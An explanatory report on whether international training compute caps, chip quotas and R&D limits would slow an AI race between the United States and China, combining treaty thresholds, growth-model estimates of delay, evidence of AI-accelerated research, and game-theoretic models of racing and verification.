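# Would training compute caps and chip quotas slow an AI race between states?

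## What a training compute cap and a chip quota would limit

A training compute cap limits the computation that may be used to train any one artificial intelligence (AI) model. A chip quota limits the AI chips that a state and the companies under it may together hold or acquire. No international agreement yet imposes either, but since 2023 researchers have drafted several that rely on similar limits. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff regard superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training everywhere. Those two countries matter most because their companies build most of the large models.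 In *Data on AI Models*, a database from the independent research institute Epoch AI, over half of the known large models came from the United States and a quarter from China.

The drafters mostly want to stop AI development before it reaches a danger point. A government that does not share their fears might still want the same limits because it is racing a rival and would prefer not to.

### How training turns computation into capability

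A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a program feeds the network data, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. The long first stage, pre-training, repeats this process over an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer improves particular skills, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

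A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, each a single addition or multiplication on a chip. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. A standard rule of thumb estimates pre-training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token (a fragment of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

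More parameters let a network store more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to learn. Both take more FLOP. Developers have found the extra compute worthwhile for years, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes better performance as the consistent result of more compute, power and data. The relationship is strong enough that Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores. On models whose true figure it knows, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is imprecise by engineering standards but still informative when models differ in compute by a factor of a hundred.

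The inference works only among models whose developers used similarly good methods. Epoch AI had to leave older, less efficient models out of the comparison, because newer ones score higher for the same compute. How much capability a given amount of training compute yields is called algorithmic efficiency, and it rises as researchers find better network designs, better data and better training recipes. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

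effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP using methods twice as efficient as last year's, the model should perform like one that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP last year. Differences in efficiency also help explain why some large models disappoint. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had more pre-training data than any model before it, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

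A cap on training compute limits only one of the two factors in that product. Scher and colleagues therefore pair their cap with a ban on much AI research. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed threshold would allow steadily better models.

### Runs, stocks, new chips and research

People who speak of "limiting compute" may have any of four limits in mind, and a state could accept one while escaping another entirely.

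The most familiar kind of cap limits a single training run, and its effect depends on what counts as part of the run. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre adds the compute used for any later fine-tuning, and for preparing the data for it, to the compute used for the original model. This stops a developer from splitting one large run into two small ones, but it does not count failed models that a person discards. Scher and colleagues use a broader definition that includes large automated searches for good training settings, as long as those searches update the model's parameters. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, experts disagree on whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and the computation used to run the finished model. Under any of these definitions, a developer may still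 train a hundred models just below the cap.

A quota on the chips a state holds limits the total computing it can do at one time, across training, experiments and serving customers, but the state could still use every permitted chip for a single training run. To write such a quota, negotiators need a common unit for different chips. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100, so two states could count the same warehouse of mixed chips and get different totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the stocks used by five American developers at the end of 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100-equivalents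 at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to 1.74 million at OpenAI.

MIRI's text requires the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in declared facilities under inspection. It does not set a chip quota, because a party may own any number of chips.

Limits on new chips restrict production or purchase but leave existing chips alone. The United States imposes one such limit on its rival China through export controls. These limits are rare in treaty plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds production caps in two: MIRI's and the "pause button" plan from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's cap is optional. The coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, may set a yearly ceiling that allows for replacing worn-out chips and for modest growth,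 to keep any member from stockpiling hardware and then withdrawing. Such a ceiling would quickly restrict the growth of computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that pace chips sold in the past twelve months make up about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold.

Finally, an R&D compute cap would limit the amount or share of compute that a developer spends on making models more capable, including failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D and the rest to serving users. It also estimates that R&D took a larger share in 2024, and that most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on single runs would leave nearly all of those experiments legal, which is why an R&D cap is a separate category. In MIRI's draft,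 Scher and colleagues restrict research by subject instead. They would forbid work on much more efficient training methods, for example, however few chips it used. Enforcing a cap on R&D compute would be difficult because experiments run on the same machines that serve users, and Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check what an existing one is being used for.

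### The published thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was the first full treaty text to include a numerical limit. It would have states ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), defends the higher threshold partly on the ground that the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute. The draft is now of historical interest, and parts of it are rough. Its ban covers the "possession and use" of systems above the threshold, with no exception for existing ones, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March and which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a lawyer could have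 argued that little of such a run counted toward the thresholds.

MIRI's proposed agreement of November 2025 (Scher et al.) fixes both faults. It counts operations in 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total, and it lets people keep running old models. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data before training, get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list. The agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, because many of them are already public and states cannot recall them.

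These are low numbers. Scher and colleagues describe 10^24 FLOP as slightly below what near-frontier models took in August 2025, and they have in mind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with relatively little compute, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five hundred times the limit. That estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague, and even the entries that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, but no plausible error would bring the run near the limit. The true record is probably higher by now, since training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and companies seldom publish the figure.

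Some proposed caps are looser. Aguirre gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of a training limit, along with 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model. The training limit would not have stopped any run on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025. Depending on the threshold, a state that agrees to "a compute cap" may be accepting a modest limit on future growth or a return to models a five-hundredth the size of today's largest.

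### From FLOP to chips and days

A treaty limits FLOP, but inspectors count chips and measure how long they run, so the limit has to be converted into chip-days. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. If about 40 percent of that does useful work, with the rest lost while chips wait for data and for one another, each chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is 1,000 chips for a month or 16 chips for about five years.

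How long a training run takes depends on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that the same 16 chips would finish in two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization. For Grok 4, dividing an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours gives about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, which is between the two assumed speeds.

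| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-days at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s | What lies there |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 29 | Miotti: regulation begins |
| 10^22 | 290 | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring begin |
| 10^23 | 2,900 | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of older models |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | Both drafts: general ban |
| 3 × 10^24 | 87,000 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 610,000 | GPT-4 |
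| 5 × 10^26 | 14 million | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | 29 million | Aguirre: example of a limit |

The conversion explains why MIRI's text sets its limit at 16 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. An owner of 16 unmonitored H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. In nine months the 16 chips would reach about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in three days. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres down to roughly that size but may miss smaller ones.

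### What "slowing a race" could mean

In the plainest sense, slowing an AI race means that some capability arrives later than it otherwise would. A delay for one country need not be a delay for others. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries stopped without enforcement elsewhere, it would be perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They are estimating how long the present frontier would stay put, and they say it is unclear how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

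A limit could also lower the rate of progress rather than delay it only once. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year and a new quota cuts its chips once to a fifth, the developer loses about a year and then grows as fast as before. If a cap instead freezes its largest training run permanently, its effective compute can rise only through algorithmic efficiency, and it falls further behind its old path every year. A one-off delay might satisfy negotiators who want time for a particular task, such as building an inspection system, but it would do little for those who worry that progress is too fast for governments to respond to.

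A state in a race skips tests and takes risks because it expects its rival to reach a capability first. A shared limit might weaken that motive even if it delayed neither side, provided each government could see that the other was bound too. It might equally strengthen the motive if it brought the two sides level, or if each suspected the other of hiding chips. The treaty drafts barely address this. Miotti's article on arms races obliges states only to negotiate in good faith about ending them, and Scher and colleagues rely on inspection. Under either text, a cap could delay a capability by a year while both governments pursued it as urgently as before, spending the money on researchers instead of chips.

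## Growth models: how much delay a compute limit would buy

Economists use growth models to estimate how fast output grows as inputs such as machinery and labour grow. AI forecasters have borrowed the method, with chips and researchers as the inputs and AI capability as the output. These models are the most direct way to estimate how many months or years of delay a proposed compute limit would cause. Published estimates range from two days to seven years. Part of that spread comes from differences in how strict the modelled limits are. Much of the rest comes from disagreement over how far researchers, human or artificial, can make up for missing chips.

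### When compute drives all progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents one of the simplest models. The paper measures capability by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

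The model has one equation for capability and one for research. The capability equation is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is some smooth function. Since A × C is effective compute, the equation amounts to a claim that effective compute alone determines how long a task a model can complete. The research equation is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

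where E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up the search for better methods, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Both are positive.

Dividing the research equation by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Suppose that E doubles every year. Efficiency climbs until A^β is rising as fast as E^λ. From then on the ratio stays put, and efficiency grows at a constant rate, λ/β times the growth rate of E. Compute has been growing so quickly that a developer would close half the distance to this steady state in a matter of months. If experiments and training runs also keep constant shares of the developer's R&D compute, the two equations reduce to

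growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more effective compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

This depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because compute and time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which their model allows only if γ is constant. They also checked this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size, so A stays fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after each combination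 of family and benchmark was given its own baseline (the shared-slope R²). The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest ones short of data, and correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9 percent.

This evidence is fairly weak. Whitfill and colleagues had to infer Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks, and they do not consider the result decisive. The result also bears only on the capability equation. The contested question is how much faster methods improve when experiments get more compute, and comparing models built with the same methods cannot answer it.

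Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that projection, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the compute growth they need falls in the slow period. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive a year late, while one due in 2033 would arrive five years late. The delays are longer still if the slight bend at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real. With a curve that allows for the bend, even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years rather than two.

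Both 2029 and 2033 now look late. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including time horizon, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Whitfill and colleagues derived their result from steady growth, which describes the recent record less well than it describes earlier years.

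A forecaster also has to estimate how fast compute would grow without the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying its product. Simple extrapolation puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moves it to around 2035. A treaty that slowed compute growth in the 2030s would therefore cause less delay than the old trend line suggests, since some of the slowdown would have happened anyway.

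### What the model implies for each kind of cap

In the equations, a cap on training compute slows progress less than a limit on all R&D compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, growth in training compute and growth in experiments contribute almost equally to progress. A cap that froze the largest training run but let experiments keep growing would remove about half of the growth in time horizon. A quota that froze the developer's whole stock of chips would in time remove nearly all of that growth, provided the developer could not keep moving chips from customers to research.

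A cap set below today's frontier would also set new models back at the start. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ, the exponent relating time horizon to training compute, at about 0.454. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, and 500^0.454 is about 17, so a new model trained at the limit with the same methods would have a time horizon about one-seventeenth as long as Grok 4's. That is a loss of about four doublings, or a little over two years of progress at the seven-month pace, though older and larger models would stay in use.

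These results all follow from a research equation with no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, they add labour to the equation, with a weight of about two thirds against one third for experimental compute, and assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The change is small because OpenAI's compute has grown so much faster than its staff. But the calculation covers human labour, which grows only as fast as a company can hire, and AI systems that do research could multiply much faster.

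### How far researchers can replace chips

AI research needs both ideas and experiments to test them, and the two can replace each other to some degree. A team short of chips can run smaller experiments, stop the failing ones early, and think longer before it starts any. Economists measure this kind of flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a producer uses when their relative price changes by one percent. A common formula for research speed R, with experimental compute E and labour L both measured relative to today's level, is

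R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits research speed however many researchers there are. Small changes in σ move that limit a lot. At σ = 0.71, unlimited labour on today's chips makes research at most 5.7 times faster, and at σ = 0.83, at most 32 times faster. At σ = 1 there is no limit, although each extra researcher adds less than the last. Above 1, enough AI researchers could work around almost any chip limit.

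Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, has argued that once AI automates AI research, better algorithms could take it from human level to superintelligence within months or years without any new hardware. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calls the shortage of compute the best objection to this view, but concludes that it may not slow progress until the late stages of the explosion. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. The objection is strongest for methods whose benefits appear only in large models, because developers cannot test them on a small scale. As frontier models grow, the same chips allow fewer tests of the relevant size.

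Attempts to settle the matter with data have made little progress because few companies have enough history to study, and the figures for their chips and staff are incomplete and partly guesswork. The answer also depends on how one treats experiment size. Compute and labour look like substitutes in the historical record if useful experiments can stay small while frontier models grow, but like complements if experiments have to grow with the models. Such data are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.71 from 0.83.

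Many forecasters therefore settle on σ = 1 with equal weights as a working assumption. The formula then becomes a square-root rule:

R = √(E × L)

With one fifth of the compute and the same researchers, research runs at √0.2, or about 45 percent, of its former speed. The developer would need five times the labour to return to full speed. With a tenth of the compute, speed falls to 32 percent, so a quota slows research by considerably less than it cuts compute.

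The loss grows once AI does the research, because AI researchers need chips to run on. If a developer loses four fifths of its chips and cuts every use equally, it has a fifth of the experiments and a fifth of the AI researchers, so research speed also falls to a fifth (√(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2). Final training runs shrink too, which leaves the developer less compute to apply its improvements to. If σ is below 1, that is another reason to expect a large loss, because AI labour would become plentiful and experiments would be the scarce input.

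Automation might also let progress accelerate on a frozen stock of chips. Suppose that AI labour grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, because a twofold improvement lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With σ = 1, research on fixed chips then accelerates only if labour's weight multiplied by λ/β exceeds one. The OpenAI estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use give 0.67 × 0.95, about 0.64, and on those numbers progress would slow each year. But a better model also makes each AI researcher cleverer, which could push the product past one, and nobody has measured by how much. People who expect a software-only explosion and people who expect a compute bottleneck could therefore both accept the square-root rule and still disagree about whether the product exceeds one.

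### How much AI already speeds up one laboratory

The best available evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

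This is measured with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR leaves open whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

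Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR is somewhat independent of the company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, though it does accept access and free use of their models.

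Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used the square-root rule to estimate what this implies about labour (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Algorithmic efficiency is only one factor in effective compute, so for better software alone to double the pace of overall progress, efficiency must grow perhaps two to three times as fast as before. By the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the required boost rises to around tenfold. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put the boost from their internal models at about twelvefold.

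These figures count against both extreme positions. If AI labour has doubled the pace, research labour matters, and a model driven by compute alone leaves it out. But if doubling the pace took ten times the labour, chips are already a severe constraint. The second inference is weaker, because Cotra derived the tenfold figure by assuming the square-root rule. Only the staff's own estimate of twelvefold is independent of that assumption, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

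### A 15 percent cap on research compute

The most specific estimate of how long a limit on R&D compute would delay AI progress comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of each AI company's compute that goes to R&D, with the rest going to customers or safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the self-reinforcing acceleration that begins when AI takes over AI research, by about a year.

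Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute broadly, to include experiments on algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of training data, the training of more capable models, and any internal use of AI that serves these purposes. Work that improves both safety and capability counts in full. Under a narrower definition, a company could keep running experiments by relabeling them as safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot draw the line precisely, and they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

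The square-root rule helps show where a figure of about a year might come from. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research before the cap. Cutting that to 15 percent leaves a little under a quarter of the research compute, so by the rule, research would run at about 48 percent of its former speed. For a company that starts at 50 percent, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, research would run at 55 percent of its former speed. However, the cap limits only the share of compute used for research, and total compute keeps growing. If the total grows 2.8-fold a year, the company's research compute returns to its pre-cap level in about 17 months, though this is still far less than it would have had without the cap. Combining a share cap with a chip quota would be much more severe, because total compute would no longer grow.

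The estimate also depends on an explosion being close. Eight days before Larsen and Dean published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They relied heavily on METR's assessment, from which they derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. A model that was so far off about the present is an unreliable guide to a policy's effect next year, and Lifland and colleagues had not settled on an explanation for the error.

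A variant of the model shows how much a single assumption can matter. In *AI Takeoff* (2026), ronbodkin, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, splits research judgement into two skills: predicting which small-scale results will hold up at scale, and recognising which measured gains have real value. AI gets feedback quickly on the first skill but slowly on the second. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything by June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is larger than the delay Larsen and Dean expect from their cap, so a government that adopted the cap and saw no intelligence explosion in 2027 could not tell whether the policy had worked.

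Larsen and Dean do not think a year is enough. They want governments to use it to establish a more durable regime, and suggest either MIRI's agreement or a plan from their own group. Their proposal is addressed to companies. Between states, the value of the delay would depend on how a rival with fewer chips responds.

### Waiting periods and a postponed training run

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limit on time instead of compute. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Amodei committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version and announced that it had put off its next pre-training run by six weeks. Forecasters soon ran all three measures through the AI Futures Project's model.

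| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
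| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent R&D compute cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the other estimates of Amodei's measures come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock explain that a 60-day wait does so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delay is still longer than the wait because the company's AI researchers are always 60 days behind what they could have been, and the faster AI improves, the more ability those 60 days represent. This also explains why Lifland's delays are longer for the later milestone.

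Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might barely slow a company that released many small upgrades. A longer wait would slow companies more, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

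In the model, postponing the training run by six weeks delays progress by only two or three days. Anthropic's experiments continue during those weeks, its existing models keep helping its researchers, and the eventual run benefits from whatever they find. Lifland thinks the true delay is a little longer, but even if the estimate were badly wrong, the delay would still be far less than six weeks.

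### Lasting limits and one-off delays

A company that stopped all research for six weeks would end up at most about six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, and probably less, since its chip deliveries would continue. Under a lasting limit the gap would keep widening, at a rate we can estimate with Whitfill and colleagues' research equation. Suppose that efficiency is growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate they infer from their data, and that β is 1, so that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. If a quota now froze the compute available for experiments, efficiency would rise 2.25-fold in the first year and reach 4.8 times its starting level after three years, instead of 43 times. Counting only efficiency, the developer would be about four months behind after one year and 21 months behind after three. The gap could widen faster if AI were doing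 the research, since slower progress would also mean weaker AI researchers the following year.

That calculation assumes a steady supply of human researchers. If AI labour can replace compute more easily than the square-root rule allows, a freeze on chips would cause less delay. The two sides of the substitution debate would therefore estimate very different delays from the same treaty.

The value of a delay depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that a pause does not maximise time at the capability levels where extra time is most valuable. A six-month halt today might delay ordinary chatbots and leave the dangerous period as short as before. The essay instead recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute that governments can adjust, with a cap on individual training runs as a backstop.

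Any limit may also end. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training compute would lead to unusually rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly lifted or evaded it and progress could catch up with where it would have been. A training compute cap without a chip quota makes catching up easy, because companies keep buying chips and running experiments during the cap. When it ends, they can use those chips and what they learned in one very large training run. Under a chip quota they would first have to buy the chips, and under an R&D compute cap they would have years of missed experiments to run.

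## Race theory: what a shared limit does to two unequal rivals

Growth models estimate how far a limit would set a developer back, but not whether a government would accept the limit or keep to it while its rival might be cheating. Economists and political scientists study those questions with game theory, working out what each side would choose given what it expects the other to do. Their conclusions depend on what they assume governments want, so game theory is better for identifying the conditions a shared limit needs than for predicting what the United States and China will do.

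### A payoff table for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much coming first matters. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. The risk of this is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, so pausing is closer to accepting a cap than to giving up the technology.

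Take two equally capable states that see no value in coming second (W = 1), in a contest where luck plays a fairly small part. The formula gives each of them these payoffs:

| | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 3, rival pauses | C = 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, though both would get 0.50 if they paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, each state does better by doing what its rival does. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. With these settings, mutual pausing becomes stable at a C of about 1.6. A state would pause regardless of its rival only if C were above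 about 8.9.

The range between 1.6 and 8.9 is the best theoretical argument for a shared limit. A state that pauses while its rival races reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent, because the rival will probably win and run the risk anyway. If the rival has also paused, the risk falls from 12 percent to zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result with a different model, in which a catastrophe that harms every player equally has no effect on the decision to race.

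Much of the disagreement over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about the size of C. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the dilemma by assuming that a state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, which leaves out catastrophe. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, like the C = 3 case, because a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive in war should also expect the race to risk a great-power war and a loss of control. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that both countries tend to accelerate when the first-mover advantage exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it does not.

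Nobody has measured C for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Most of that evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

### When one state is ahead

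Inequality makes restraint harder for the state that is behind. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and C is 2. The leader does better by pausing, whatever the follower does. If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.10 by pausing too and 0.18 by racing, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. The stable outcome is that the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Perfect inspection would not help, because the follower would be worse off under a mutual pause than without one and would refuse to sign. The follower would prefer to pause alongside such a leader only if C were at least about 3.7.

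The models disagree about weak followers, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries in others. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize for coming first is large, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

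### What verification changes

Quick detection removes most of the reward for cheating. In the table's C = 1 case, a state that secretly races while its rival pauses gets 0.57. If the rival notices at once and starts racing too, the cheater gets about 0.28, less than the 0.50 it had under the agreement. A verified cap can therefore hold even in a prisoner's dilemma.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out the same decision in four quantities. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth U(W), P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins. If losing is worth nothing, defection pays when

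(1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) × U(W) > 1

Suppose winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. A state that cheats and gets a long undetected head start might win 80 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is then 1.36 times the value of the agreement, so it cheats. If inspectors catch it early, its chance of winning is close to 50 percent and the ratio falls to 0.85, so it complies. But verification doesn't reduce the value of winning. If winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, the ratio is about 1.28 even with early detection, and the state still cheats.

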